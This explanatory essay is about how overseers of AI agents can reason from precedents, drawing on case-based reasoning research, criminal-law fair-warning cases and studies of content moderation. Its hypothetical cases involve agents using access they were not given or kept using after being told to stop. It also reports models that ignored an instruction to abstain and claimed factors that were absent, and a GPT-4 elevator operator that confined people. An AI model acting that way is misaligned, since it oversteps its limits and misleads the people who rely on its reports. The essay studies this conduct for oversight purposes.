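Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, measured conflict in several data sets by treating each row as a case. They used the result model and called a case consistent if no other case forced the opposite outcome. The model requires a record of which outcome each feature favours, which they estimated from the data. The table gives two figures where two statistical methods, correlation and logistic regression, led to different results.

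| Data | Cases | Consistent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving a fictional phone company | 7,010 | 59.2% or 95.6% |
| University admission | 500 | 80.2% or 91.2% |
| Mushroom samples | 8,124 | 98.8% or 100% |
| Reoffending within two years | 5,873 | 8.1% |
| Simplified reoffending data, relabelled by a fixed rule | 907 | 100% |
| Dutch tort law, outcomes computed from a rule | 1,024 | 98.6% |
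| Fictional welfare benefit, outcomes computed from a rule | 99,988 | 71.1% or 48.5% |

The very low figure comes from records of people assessed by COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict reoffending. Two unusual cases account for much of the conflict. A 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences reoffended. Under the result model, her case implies that anyone younger with a longer record will reoffend too, unless they have a feature in their favour that she lacked. This contradicts the records of 2,296 of the 2,859 people who did not reoffend. A 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences did not reoffend, and his case contradicts the records of 1,765 of the 3,014 people who did.

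These outcomes record whether people reoffended, not decisions that anyone made by following precedent. When van Woerkom and colleagues kept only age and earlier offences and replaced the real outcomes with those of a simple rule for predicting risk, every case was consistent. The 8.1% is therefore a poor guide to how often courts or ethics boards contradict themselves, and the study could not measure that because none of its data sets contains the decisions of a real court.

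The overseers can learn more from the welfare data. A single rule determined every outcome, so the decisions were consistent, yet many cases appear to conflict. The benefit helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital. Living near the hospital counts in favour of the claim if the spouse is an inpatient and against it if the spouse is an outpatient. This violates the result model's assumption that a feature always favours the same side. Removing distance, patient type and sex, and adjusting the rule accordingly, raised consistency to 100%.

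An apparent conflict may therefore come from a mistake in the list of factors. Before overruling Case A or G, the overseers should reread both files to check whether undoing the act (n3) deserved credit in each.

The result model would also miss a conflict like the one between A and G, so a case base that records reasons can contain more conflicts than these percentages show.

### Ways to treat a tie

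If the files were right and neither precedent outranks the other, the overseers could count precedents. Canavotto suggests preferring the decision that fewer cases defeat, provided that at least as many cases support it as support the alternative. In Situation E the count is tied. If another panel repeated the decision in Case G, two cases would support clearing the agent and only one would defeat that decision, so the overseers would clear the agent.

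Counting is simple and easy to explain, but it treats every case as an independent vote. The panel that repeated Case G might only have been following it. A mistake that several panels copied would then outweigh one panel's careful decision. Canavotto proposes counting only as a guide to choosing between permissible decisions. She leaves open what to do when some possible reasons for an outcome score higher on the count than the opposing decision and others score lower.

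The overseers could instead follow the most similar case. *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law* (Nouwens, Borg and Prakken, 2024) examines this method for the office that decides whether people in the Netherlands are medically fit to drive. The standard version scores each past case by its similarity to the new one and suggests the outcome of the closest. It does not assume that a feature favours a particular outcome.

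If the overseers score similarity by counting how many of the six factors match, they would clear the agent in Situation E, because Case G matches on all six and Case A on five. They would condemn the agent in Situation F because Case A is the closest, with four matches, but the method should not give an answer there.

Similarity can even contradict an outcome that past cases force. Suppose an agent uses access nobody gave it, hides nothing and undoes the act, but an outsider loses money. The facts are {v1, v3, n3}. The closest case is G, with five matches, and its agent was cleared. But the overseers in Case A ranked {v1, v3} above {n3}, and no later case conflicts with that ranking, so this act must be a violation. Similarity should therefore be used only after checking whether past cases force an outcome. A master's thesis, *Combining A Fortiori Reasoning and a Similarity Measure in Case-Based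 Reasoning*, combines the two methods because *a fortiori* reasoning alone leaves a significant number of cases undecided.

A default outcome avoids these calculations. Criminal courts, for example, often resolve doubt in favour of the accused. But a default can fail within a larger system. *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020) describes a program that presumes innocence and treats past cases as arguments for or against that presumption. After one conviction for homicide, it predicts guilt in every later homicide. It makes no exception for self-defence until a court acquits somebody on that ground, so the presumption does not protect the first person with a good new excuse.

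The same kind of program has a worse problem with conflicting cases. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (2021) shows that if two cases have the same facts and opposite outcomes, the program may reject every past case and still predict guilt, because the conflict also prevents it from accepting its presumption of innocence. A default for ties should therefore be a separate final step, and it should be tested on conflicting cases.

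The right default also depends on its purpose. If the overseers are judging a past act, clearing the agent in a tie leaves at most one wrong act uncorrected. If they are telling agents what they may do from now on, the same default could permit the act thousands of times. That may be acceptable for an act like E, which the agent can fully undo, but reckless for one that permanently destroys data.

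A system can also abstain. This avoids a false answer but leaves the agent to act or wait without guidance. Waiting can do harm, as in Situation F, where an agent that waited for permission might have let the worse harm happen. So a company that wants its agents to abstain must also tell them what to do in the meantime.

Referring the case to a person takes longer and uses up expert attention, but it can produce a decision that somebody is accountable for. The Dutch national police have used the result model this way, in a system that helps staff classify web shops that may be fraudulent. To end the tie between A and G, the overseers have to overrule one of them. If they only find a violation in E, the rankings from both A and G remain on file, and the next identical act will be undecided again.

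### Whether language models abstain

Abstaining and referring both require the system to detect that the precedents do not support an answer. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, tested whether language models do this. They gave eight models invented trade secret cases described by CATO's factors and asked for a three-part argument: the plaintiff's argument using one precedent, the defendant's response using another, and the plaintiff's rebuttal.

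In 30 of the tests, the new case shared no factor with either precedent. The models were instructed to state this in a set phrase and stop, but most of them usually wrote an argument anyway.

| Model | Tests in which it stopped, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 |
| QwQ-32B | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o-mini | 0 |

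The unsupported arguments were hard to spot because most of the factors they mentioned were in the cases. GPT-4o wrote about the plaintiff's strong points without connecting them to any precedent. In one test, the DeepSeek model reasoned that it should look for shared factors and stop if there were none, then claimed that two factors were present in both cases. A reviewer who checked only whether the facts were real would have missed many of these failures.

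The test measures whether models follow an instruction, which is slightly different from whether they can identify when precedents give no support. In the example Zhang and colleagues print, the new case has two factors for the plaintiff and none for the defendant. In one precedent, the plaintiff won with two factors against them and none in their favour. The cases share no factors, but the new plaintiff's case is stronger, so under the result model the precedent requires a decision for the plaintiff. A model that argued for the plaintiff on this basis would have failed the test.

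All eight models are now old. More recently, in October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* tested models on questions about what an earlier case had decided. When the right answer was missing and "none of these" was an option, the six ordinary language models chose a wrong holding 38–86% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, and Claude Haiku 5.5, at 81%, was not much better than the far older GPT-4o-mini. None of the six was its maker's strongest model, and those with a reasoning setting used little reasoning, so the best current models may do better.

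The study also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding only 30% of the time. But it abstained on 26% of the questions that did have a right answer, compared with 4% for Gemini. A system that abstained this often would send the overseers many cases that their precedents already settle.

Making models more capable may not solve the problem. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger or more accurate models were not reliably better at abstaining. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that most models tended to answer when the text they received was insufficient, and that larger model families had no clear advantage. One likely cause is that tests usually give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so models score higher by guessing.

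A second model can catch some of the errors. In *Commit or Abstain?*, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4% when Gemini's answer was accepted only if a decision model agreed, but unnecessary referrals to a person rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The change is worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an unnecessary referral. When a wrong citation was counted as ten times worse, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half the questions to a person and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less.

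The overseers' problem is easier because their cases already have factors and recorded reasons. An ordinary program can apply Canavotto's test and report that no past case defeats either outcome in Situation F, and that each outcome in Situation E has past cases that support it and past cases that defeat it.

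## Whether a prohibition nobody had stated may be enforced

Suppose the overseers find a violation in Situation F, although nobody had previously said whether preventing a worse harm (n2) excuses unauthorised access. Even if the overseers reasoned well from the past cases, the people who run the agent could object that they had no way of knowing the rule when the agent acted. Criminal lawyers have long argued about this objection, because a court that infers a prohibition can also imprison someone for breaking it.

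### No crime without law

The principle of no crime without law, in Latin *nullum crimen sine lege*, holds that only the law can define a crime, and that it must do so before the act. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights contains this principle, and governments may not suspend it even in wartime. In *Case of S.W. v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights said that the article also forbids courts to stretch a criminal law to the accused's disadvantage, for example by analogy. The law need not be written, so past court decisions can define a crime if people can find those decisions and foresee from them what will make someone liable.

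American courts speak of fair warning. The US Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Lanier* (1997) describes three forms of the requirement:

- Vagueness: courts may not enforce a statute so unclear that ordinary people have to guess what it means.
- Lenity: if a criminal statute is ambiguous, courts apply it only to conduct that it clearly covers.
- Novel construction: courts may not punish an act under a new reading of a statute if neither the statute nor any earlier decision had fairly disclosed that the act was covered.

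David Lanier, a Tennessee judge, sexually assaulted several women in his chambers. Prosecutors charged him under a statute that punishes officials for violating constitutional rights. An appeals court set the convictions aside, partly because no Supreme Court precedent had applied the right to "fundamentally similar" facts. The Supreme Court rejected that test. Justice Souter wrote that a general rule from past cases can obviously cover an act that no court has yet judged. Nobody has ever sued welfare officials for selling foster children into slavery, but officials who sold children could not claim a lack of warning. But if an earlier case expressly left a question open, fair warning may require a precedent with very similar facts.

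*Reconstructing the Rule of Lenity* gives two reasons for lenity: it leaves the definition of crimes to the legislature, and it spares people from guessing what a criminal statute means. Judges disagree about how much doubt lenity requires. According to SCOTUSblog, which covers the US Supreme Court, lenity traditionally applied when a reasonable doubt remained after a court had used the ordinary tools of interpretation. In 1974 the Court said it required a "grievous ambiguity", and the rule is now "in disarray".

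### Judges as guardians of morals

The House of Lords came close to creating a crime in *Shaw v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1961). After Parliament banned prostitutes from soliciting in the street, Shaw published the *Ladies' Directory*, a booklet of their contact details. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to corrupt public morals. He argued that English law had no such offence, but the Lords held that it did. Viscount Simonds said that courts keep a "residual power" over conduct that harms the public welfare, because Parliament cannot anticipate every kind of wrongdoing. Lord Reid dissented, arguing that courts may not create new offences.

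The majority relied on Lord Mansfield's idea, then almost two centuries old, that courts are the guardians of public morals. This idea is so general that it could make a great many acts criminal, and it gave Shaw little help in working out whether publishing his booklet was one of them. Popple (1989), in *The right to protection from retroactive criminal law*, argues that what Shaw did was not a recognised crime when he did it.

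Simonds's argument about unforeseen wrongs also fits the facts poorly. A letter in The Spectator (1961) pointed out that Parliament almost certainly foresaw such advertisements when it passed the ban on soliciting. If legislators foresaw an act and did not prohibit it, they may have meant to allow it, in which case a court that prohibits it overrides their choice.

In *Regina v Knuller (Publishing, Printing and Promotions) Ltd* (1972), the House of Lords disowned the power to create offences, holding that only Parliament could do so, but it did not overrule *Shaw*. The defendants had published a magazine with advertisements for homosexual services. Lord Reid still thought *Shaw* was wrong, but he voted to keep it and to apply it to reasonably similar cases until Parliament changed the law, because he thought certainty required a very good reason for reversing a past decision.

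Legal certainty supports opposite conclusions in these two cases. In 1961 it was a reason not to convict Shaw, who could not have looked up the offence. By 1972 the offence was on record, so certainty was a reason to keep it. A bad inference can therefore become hard to remove once a court has enforced it, even though nobody would make it today.

The House of Lords held in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Withers* (1974) that there was no crime of conspiracy to effect a public mischief. The Lords reasoned that the offence was too uncertain to be fair to a defendant, and that judges had no power to extend the criminal law to acts that nobody had previously thought criminal.

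### Gradual change and the essence of an offence

In *S.W.*, the European Court had to decide how far judges may develop an existing crime. A man had forced his wife to have sex in September 1990. Under long-standing English law, a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, on the theory that she had consented by marrying him. From 1949, judges had made exceptions, for example where a court had ordered the couple to live apart. In March 1991, in another man's case, the Court of Appeal declared that the immunity no longer existed. The trial judge in *S.W.* followed that ruling, and the jury convicted.

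The European Court unanimously upheld the conviction. It accepted that judges may clarify criminal liability from case to case if the result is consistent with the essence of the offence and reasonably foreseeable. English judges had distinguished the old rule so often, adding exceptions over decades, that a lawyer could have foreseen that they might overrule it.

The evidence on whether the change was foreseeable is mixed. The day before the assault, England's Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had provisionally proposed abolishing the immunity, but the husband argued that the Law Commission expected Parliament to make the change. In November 1990 one English judge held that the immunity was gone, and fifteen days later another held, with regret, that it survived. The European Commission of Human Rights, which considered the complaint first, had rejected it by eleven votes to six.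 One dissenting opinion called the change fundamental, not a clarification, because a list of exceptions normally implies that the rule still stands.

The argument from the essence of the offence is stronger. The husband did not dispute that his conduct would have been rape if the victim had not been his wife. The same dissent acknowledged that prosecutors could already have charged him with assault, so he could not have thought the act innocent. He could complain only that it counted as a different crime with a different penalty.

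### The American cases

In 1812 the US Supreme Court refused to let federal courts infer crimes from the common law. The Federal Judicial Center's *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (2020) recounts how two Connecticut editors reprinted a claim that President Jefferson had persuaded Congress to secretly pay Napoleon two million dollars. A grand jury charged them with seditious libel, although the statute against it had expired in 1801. Justice Johnson wrote that Congress must first make an act a crime and fix its punishment. He discussed who had the power to create crimes, but not whether the editors had fair warning. His ruling left the states free to keep their own common-law crimes.

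The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964) on the question of warning. In 1960 two Black students sat down in the restaurant of a South Carolina drugstore that welcomed Black customers in every other department. No sign barred them from the restaurant when they sat down. An employee then put up a "no trespassing" sign, and the students stayed when the manager asked them to leave. The state's trespass statute prohibited entering land after notice not to enter. The state supreme court read it as also prohibiting staying after notice to leave, and upheld their convictions.

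The US Supreme Court reversed the convictions. For 95 years, South Carolina's decisions on the statute had emphasised notice before entry. The state court took its wider reading from civil trespass cases about whether an owner could use reasonable force to remove somebody. Justice Brennan reasoned that applying an unforeseeable reading to past acts works exactly like a retroactive statute, which the Constitution forbids. He added that a precise statute can mislead people more than a vague one, because it gives them a false sense of security, while vague wording at least warns them that the statute might cover what they plan to do.

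*Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001) shows that judges have some discretion to change criminal law retroactively. Wilbert Rogers stabbed a man who died about 15 months later. Under an old common-law rule, a killing was murder only if the victim died within a year and a day. Tennessee's supreme court abolished the rule and upheld Rogers's murder conviction. The US Supreme Court affirmed 5–4. Justice O'Connor wrote that judges may change a common-law doctrine retroactively unless the change is "unexpected and indefensible" in light of earlier law. Medical progress had made the rule obsolete, most jurisdictions that had recently considered it had abolished it, and no reported Tennessee decision had rested on it.

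Justice Scalia replied in dissent that fair warning means warning of what the law is, not warning that it might change. He accepted that courts must apply existing law to new facts, but the Tennessee court had abolished a rule that it admitted was in force. Most of the other jurisdictions had abolished the rule by legislation or by rulings that applied only to later crimes, so Rogers had little reason to expect a retroactive change.

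### Weighing the two sides

Inferred prohibitions are easiest to defend when the act is plainly wrong and closely resembles an existing crime. A person who harms somebody in a new way has a weak claim to go free merely because no legislator had thought of it. A ban on all judicial development of the law would also be unworkable, because even a carefully written statute leaves doubtful cases that courts must interpret.

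The argument is much weaker for acts like Shaw's, which some people condemn and others tolerate. The accused has no text to consult, and the judges' own moral views may determine the result. Tests of foreseeability help less than they seem to, because judges apply them when they already know how the law developed.

Under *Bouie*, the actual expectations of defendants are irrelevant, and courts look only at the statute and other relevant law. So it does not matter that Rogers surely was not counting on the year-and-a-day rule when he stabbed someone. This is sensible, because *Bouie* also protects people who never reach court. If judges could enlarge a crime whenever a defendant hadn't read the statute, people who do read it could not depend on it.

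### When the constrained party is an AI system

None of these courts was judging a machine, so applying their reasoning to the agent is an inference. Kolt and colleagues point out that AI systems are not currently legal persons with rights and duties, and that human-centred legal concepts such as intent may not suit them.

Fairness to the accused seems to matter less for an agent. Retroactive punishment is unfair mainly because it takes away people's liberty or property for something they had reason to think was allowed. Withdrawing an agent's access or retraining it is more like removing a trespasser from a shop than convicting one. This would need rethinking if agents turned out to have interests that such measures could harm.

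The people around the agent do have such interests. Suppose a company gives an agent access to a database and later tells it to stop, but the agent keeps using it. The overseers' factor v1 covers access that nobody had given the agent, and the company did give it this access. Stretching v1 to cover the act resembles what South Carolina's court did in *Bouie*. If the overseers stretch v1 only to correct the agent, it is hard to see who has been treated unfairly. If they also fine the contractor who runs the agent, the contractor can make the same objection as the students in *Bouie*.

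The overseers should therefore decide separately whether an act was wrong and whether to penalise anyone for it. In Situation F, they could record a violation as guidance for the future and penalise nobody. Scalia's distinction supports at least the finding of a violation, because no earlier case had ranked n2 and the overseers would be applying their precedents to new facts. Overruling Case G is different, because that case had cleared using unauthorised access and then undoing the act, and anyone who later let an agent do this was following an existing decision. The new rule can govern agents immediately, but the overseers should penalise people only for acts committed after they announce it.

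Lenity, the rule that ambiguous criminal laws are read in the defendant's favor, is better suited to judging past acts than to deciding what an agent should do next. Doubt about whether an act is prohibited is a poor reason for an agent to go ahead with it when it can't be undone, and so is a default rule for ties.

Predictability matters as much for agents as for people. A user who gives an agent a task needs to know whether it will stop halfway because of a case the user has never seen. The European Court's requirements that law be accessible and foreseeable are useful here, even though Article 7 does not protect software. Overseers can make their rules accessible by publishing decisions and reasons promptly. In *S.W.*, the husband complained that a relevant ruling from July 1990 had not been reported when he acted in September. To keep rules foreseeable, overseers should be especially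 careful about widening a precise published rule, because users will have planned around its exact words.

The argument about who may make rules also applies to AI systems. Kolt and colleagues object that companies often choose the principles for their AI systems opaquely and with too little public input. Overseers who infer prohibitions in private would make this worse. If a company's board has approved the written rules, overseers who add a major new prohibition are making a decision that belongs to the board, much as federal judges would have made Congress's decision for it in *Hudson*. An agent that infers a prohibition has even less authority. It could reasonably hold back from a doubtful act while it asks the overseers, but it should not treat its inference as settled or penalise anyone else for breaking the inferred prohibition.

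## Using past cases to moderate content and train AI systems

To have a program judge thousands of acts, the overseers can give it written rules, past decisions or both. Social media platforms face the same choice on a much larger scale, and researchers have measured how well each option works there. Explaining a rule through its cases is an older idea, and engineering ethics offers a clear example.

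### Principles defined by cases

The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to put public safety first, but that rule alone doesn't settle what an engineer must do when a client wants to keep quiet about a defect. The society's Board of Ethical Review answers such questions in published opinions, which cite parts of the code and earlier cases.

Bruce McLaren's program SIROCCO defined each principle in the code by the cases to which the board had applied it. Given a new case, it suggested which principles and past cases an engineer should consult, but people still decided the verdict. Its successor, ProEthica (2025 and 2026), uses language models for this kind of work.

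The overseers could treat a principle such as "respect people's control over their own systems" in the same way. Case A would show that undoing an intrusion doesn't make up for it, and Case C would show that the affected person's agreement can. Someone with only the principle's wording would have to guess both points.

### Instructions against examples

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, September 2026) compared written policy with example decisions on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. A quarter of the posts were a random sample. The rest were posts Bluesky had labelled as violations, similar posts it had left alone, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged each post, and a third settled their disagreements.

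The written policy was 3,014 words long and covered the types of violation, the reasons for prohibiting them, and detailed rules with exceptions. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers substituted those of Hive, the automated service that assigns some of its labels. In the other condition, the models received ten posts that Bluesky had labelled for each type of violation, along with ten safe posts. The best examples were the posts closest to the average for their label.

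The table shows the results on the random posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were harmful, recall is the share of harmful posts that the model flagged, and F1 combines the two into a score from 0 to 1.

| Model | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | written policy | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | examples | 53% | 67% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 | written policy | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
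| GPT-5.6 | examples | 27% | 88% | 0.42 |
| Gemma 4 | written policy | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | examples | 31% | 92% | 0.47 |
| Bluesky's own system | | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

Only 2.7% of the random posts were harmful, or about 27 in 1,000, so the gap between Gemini's two scores amounts to roughly one extra false alarm. GPT-5.6 and Gemma 4 caught many more of the harmful posts with examples than with the other kind of guidance, but they also raised more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a missed post is worse than a false alarm, which F1 doesn't take into account.

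Including examples also made Gemma 4 more than six times slower and multiplied the cost of using Gemini by 2.7 and GPT-5.6 by 32. Much of the added time and cost came from the images in the example posts, so the overseers would pay less for short written case files.

Showing the models the labelled posts most similar to the new one made them flag too many posts, often as rude. This may be because most of the examples were violations. Bluesky mainly uses nine labels, so the examples would have included about 90 violations and only ten safe posts. If those violations also closely resemble the new post, they are good evidence that it is a violation too. Detailed written rules, by contrast, roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged, probably because the rules spelled out exceptions.

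The examples also included decisions that the researchers thought were wrong. Of the posts that Bluesky had labelled, they judged about 16% to be harmless. A model that learned from those decisions would be marked wrong for following them, so the comparison may understate how much good examples help. However, the researchers were not professional moderators, and some of those disagreements may be their own mistakes.

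### Adding precedents to a full list of rules

A platform can use both rules and cases. In October 2026, Mazzoni and Failla tested what precedents add when a model already has every rule (*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*). They used Jev, the decision model that often abstained in *Commit or Abstain?*, and a similar model called Laya.

The Reddit test pairs comments from the same discussion, one that broke a named rule of its community and one that counts as compliant. A second test uses 3,302 sentences and Facebook's 41 policies on hate speech. In each test, the model had to identify the broken rule or answer that none was broken. It was given only the rules, only the five most similar past cases, or both.

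The table gives Jev's results. The false-alarm figures for Facebook are estimates from the published accuracy and recall.

| Test | Information | Compliant items wrongly flagged | Violations matched to the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | rules | 31.7% | 37.1% |
| | rules and precedents | 32.2% | 62.3% |
| | precedents | 18.9% | 63.9% |
| Reddit test set, all communities | rules | 38.6% | 35.3% |
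| | rules and precedents | 36.8% | 43.9% |
| | precedents | 10.0% | 26.5% |
| Facebook policies | rules | about 68% | 27.6% |
| | rules and precedents | about 52% | 54.3% |
| | precedents | about 39% | 44.1% |

On Reddit, adding precedents to the rules helped Jev identify the right rule but barely changed the number of false alarms. On the Facebook sentences, it reduced false alarms but raised the share of violations that Jev missed altogether from 1.8% to 3.5%. Among 1,000 violations and 1,000 compliant sentences, these changes would mean nearly 160 fewer false alarms and about 17 more missed violations.

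Jev made more mistakes on actual violations when it had precedents but no rules. On the Facebook sentences, it missed 9.7% of the violations. On the full Reddit test set, false alarms fell to 10%, but Jev matched fewer violations to the right rule than it had with the rules alone. It could choose only a rule that one of the five precedents had broken, or answer that there was no violation, so it couldn't identify the right rule if none of the five had broken it. Jev had hundreds of past discussions to draw on for each of the six large communities, which may be why precedents alone worked so much better there.

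A new overseer panel with three cases, like a small community, has few precedents. It should give the model its written rules along with the cases, because the model would otherwise miss any prohibition that no case covers yet.

Laya benefited much less. In the six communities, adding precedents to the rules reduced the share of its answers that were exactly right from 38.1% to 36.7%. The value of precedents therefore depends on the model, so the overseers would need to test their own model.

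Mazzoni and Failla also tried Jev on the Bluesky posts, with written descriptions in place of the images. Giving it the five most similar posts raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 86.7%, although similar posts had made the models in Majumdar and colleagues' study perform worse. One likely reason is that the similar posts given to Jev could be harmful or harmless, whereas those in the earlier study were all violations. The studies also used different models and sources of labels, so the comparison isn't clean. But the difference in results fits the general point that an inferred prohibition will be too broad if the record has too few cleared cases.

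### Letting retrieved cases vote

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses past cases to determine the decision directly, unlike the systems described so far, in which a model reads the cases and then forms its own judgment. The researchers work for Xiaohongshu, the company behind the Chinese social network RedNote, and published the method in November.

Their system handles a new post in four steps:

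1. A model called NoteCap turns the text, images, video and sound into a structured summary. It keeps the suspicious passages word for word, because a paraphrase might lose the phrase that matters.
2. The system retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of past decisions.
3. Each case votes for its own label, but only if its similarity to the new post reaches a threshold set for that case. Cases whose risk is only implicit have higher thresholds, so they vote only on very close matches.
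4. The label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the system chooses the one whose supporting cases are more similar on average.

If the labels are still tied, or if no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a person. In tests with a library of 40,000 cases, no ties between the leading labels remained. Sending unmatched posts to a person is a sensible safeguard, since there is always a nearest case, even when nothing in the library is relevant.

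Lu and colleagues tested the system on posts that set men and women against each other. Expert moderators had sorted these posts into four levels of risk. The researchers then added exceptions to the policy, which changed the correct label for 20% of the posts. The table shows recall, the share of posts at each level that a method identified correctly, averaged over the four levels.

| Method | Original policy | After the change |
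|---|---|---|
| Voting cases | 84% | 83% |
| Trained classifier that also reads retrieved cases | 79% | 66% |
| Model trained on labelled posts | 77% | 66% |
| Untrained model with the written policy | 50% | 46% |

The voting system adapted to the new policy because the researchers relabelled the affected cases in its library. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 cases needed new labels. No model needed retraining, but somebody had to work out how the new exceptions applied to thousands of posts. For a large platform with paid moderators, that may be cheaper than retraining. The overseers have only a handful of cases and could relabel them in an afternoon.

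The result is weaker evidence that cases generally work better than written rules. The voting system had 40,000 labelled cases and a summarising model trained on another 100,000 annotated posts, while the model with the written policy had no training for the task. A fairer test would give the same labelled posts to a model that also had the rules.

Voting also ignores the reasons for past decisions, which the library stores only for auditors. Suppose the overseers used this method on Situation E with only Cases A, B and C on file. A case votes if it matches on at least five of the six factors. Case A would vote for a violation and Case C for clearing the agent. Both match on exactly five factors, so the tie would go to a person. Yet under the reason model, the overseers' reason in Case A already settles Situation E. Situation F would also go to a person, because no case would reach the threshold.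 That referral would be right, since nobody has decided whether preventing a worse harm is an excuse.

### When models read the same rule differently

Constitutional AI, a common method for shaping an AI system's own behaviour, starts from written principles. A model answers a request, a copy of the model criticises the answer in light of one principle, and the model revises the answer. Developers train on the revised answers. A model then chooses which answer in each of several further pairs better fits a principle, and its choices guide more training. At both stages, a model has to interpret the principle.

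*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how unpredictable this can be. GPT-4 played the operator of an elevator and had to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm through inaction. After being told of a deadly epidemic and a lockdown, it shut a couple in the elevator to protect them. Later it let them out, reasoning that keeping them there was becoming more harmful.

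To measure the problem, the researchers took 56 rules from a constitution that Anthropic published for its AI model Claude. Five open models judged whether answers in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that requires an answer to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of the conversations.

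These figures make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is, because a conversation counts as a disagreement even if only one of the five models differs. If each model independently departed from a shared answer 13% of the time, at least one would differ in half of the conversations. But a developer who used only one of these models to train another would unknowingly adopt that model's interpretation of the rules. All five tended to interpret the rules broadly, and a broad interpretation of a prohibition forbids more.

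One of two remedies He and colleagues tried was to give the models 12 instructions for interpreting rules, adapted from the methods judges use to read statutes. For example, a model might have to keep closely to a rule's wording or read it in light of the rule's purpose. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. The best instruction varied from rule to rule, and only a few instructions helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

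The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger one judged conversations under each wording, using each of the 12 methods of interpretation. The researchers kept wordings that made the 12 verdicts agree. They measured disagreement on a scale from 0 (all verdicts the same) to 1 (an even split). For five rules, average disagreement on 5,000 new conversations fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

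Most of the seven human reviewers thought the chosen wordings didn't substantially change the rules' meaning, but some of the changes look important. For example, a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery became a ban on promoting or condoning them. An answer that says nothing about torture could break the original rule but not the new one. Three of the five rules changed from a duty into a prohibition in this way. Prohibitions may be easier to judge consistently, because most answers to ordinary requests plainly don't break them.

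The rewriting test used one model following 12 instructions, so it doesn't show that different models would agree on the new wording. Agreement also doesn't make a verdict correct, since five overseers could all misread Case A and reach the same wrong verdict.

### Following precedents or only reading them

Precedents are another way to make interpretation more consistent. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025; first circulated in 2023) tested this with both people and language models. A decision-maker sees the past cases most similar to a new one and marks which apply. The outcomes of the marked cases then determine the verdict.

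In one task, members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments. In another, people from two groups with different experiences of online abuse rated how toxic posts were. The 95 participants each used either 15 retrieved cases or the written guidelines. Accuracy meant agreement with how the community or group had judged the same items.

In four of the five groups, people who followed precedents were 16 to 23 percentage points more accurate than people who used the guidelines. For language models, the advantage in those groups was 21 to 33 points. In the fifth group, r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they have behaved badly, neither people nor models did significantly better with precedents. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents have less to clarify there because the moderators are lenient.

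After reading the cases, participants also gave their own verdicts, without having to follow the precedents. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not detectably more accurate than verdicts based on the guidelines. The gain came from having to follow the cases. Participants apparently recognised which precedents applied but sometimes decided otherwise. In r/AmItheAsshole, the free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those based on the guidelines.

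This is some of the best direct evidence for treating past decisions as binding, but the measure of accuracy favours that approach, because copying a group's decisions in similar cases is bound to be a strong method of reproducing its decisions. The study can't show that the verdicts were fair, or that a community would still endorse them. The models also had to consider each past case separately because the prompt couldn't hold them all. Current models don't have that limit, so the comparison with guidelines would be worth repeating.

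Chen and Zhang, like He and colleagues, tried their method on working models, but neither study trained an AI system to follow the resulting decisions or rules. Their evidence is about how models judge acts, and a model may still do something it correctly judges to be wrong.

### Building a collection of cases for training

*Case Repositories* goes further towards training by proposing how to produce the cases. Its researchers began with 33 legal questions that people might ask an AI system, many of them taken from a Reddit forum for legal advice. In six workshops, 20 lawyers and law students discussed what an AI system should answer and which facts would change their minds. For a question from the owner of a mobile game company, these facts included whether children played the games and whether advertisers collected the players' data.

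GPT-4 then wrote new versions of each question that varied one fact at a time. In one version of the game company's question, the advertisers collect no data. In another they collect data separately, and in a third they share it with the company. Under the proposal, members of the public would rate several possible answers to each version, from a refusal to detailed advice, for how appropriate and how harmful they are.

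Case C differs from each violation in two ways, so it would also help the overseers to get verdicts on invented variants that change one fact at a time. Those verdicts could show which difference mattered.

The 2023 paper describes a process and some first results, but no model was trained. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, notes that this was still true in 2024, when he wrote most of the essay. He later began working with the same team. His essay makes a legal argument for combining cases with written principles and does not include an experiment.

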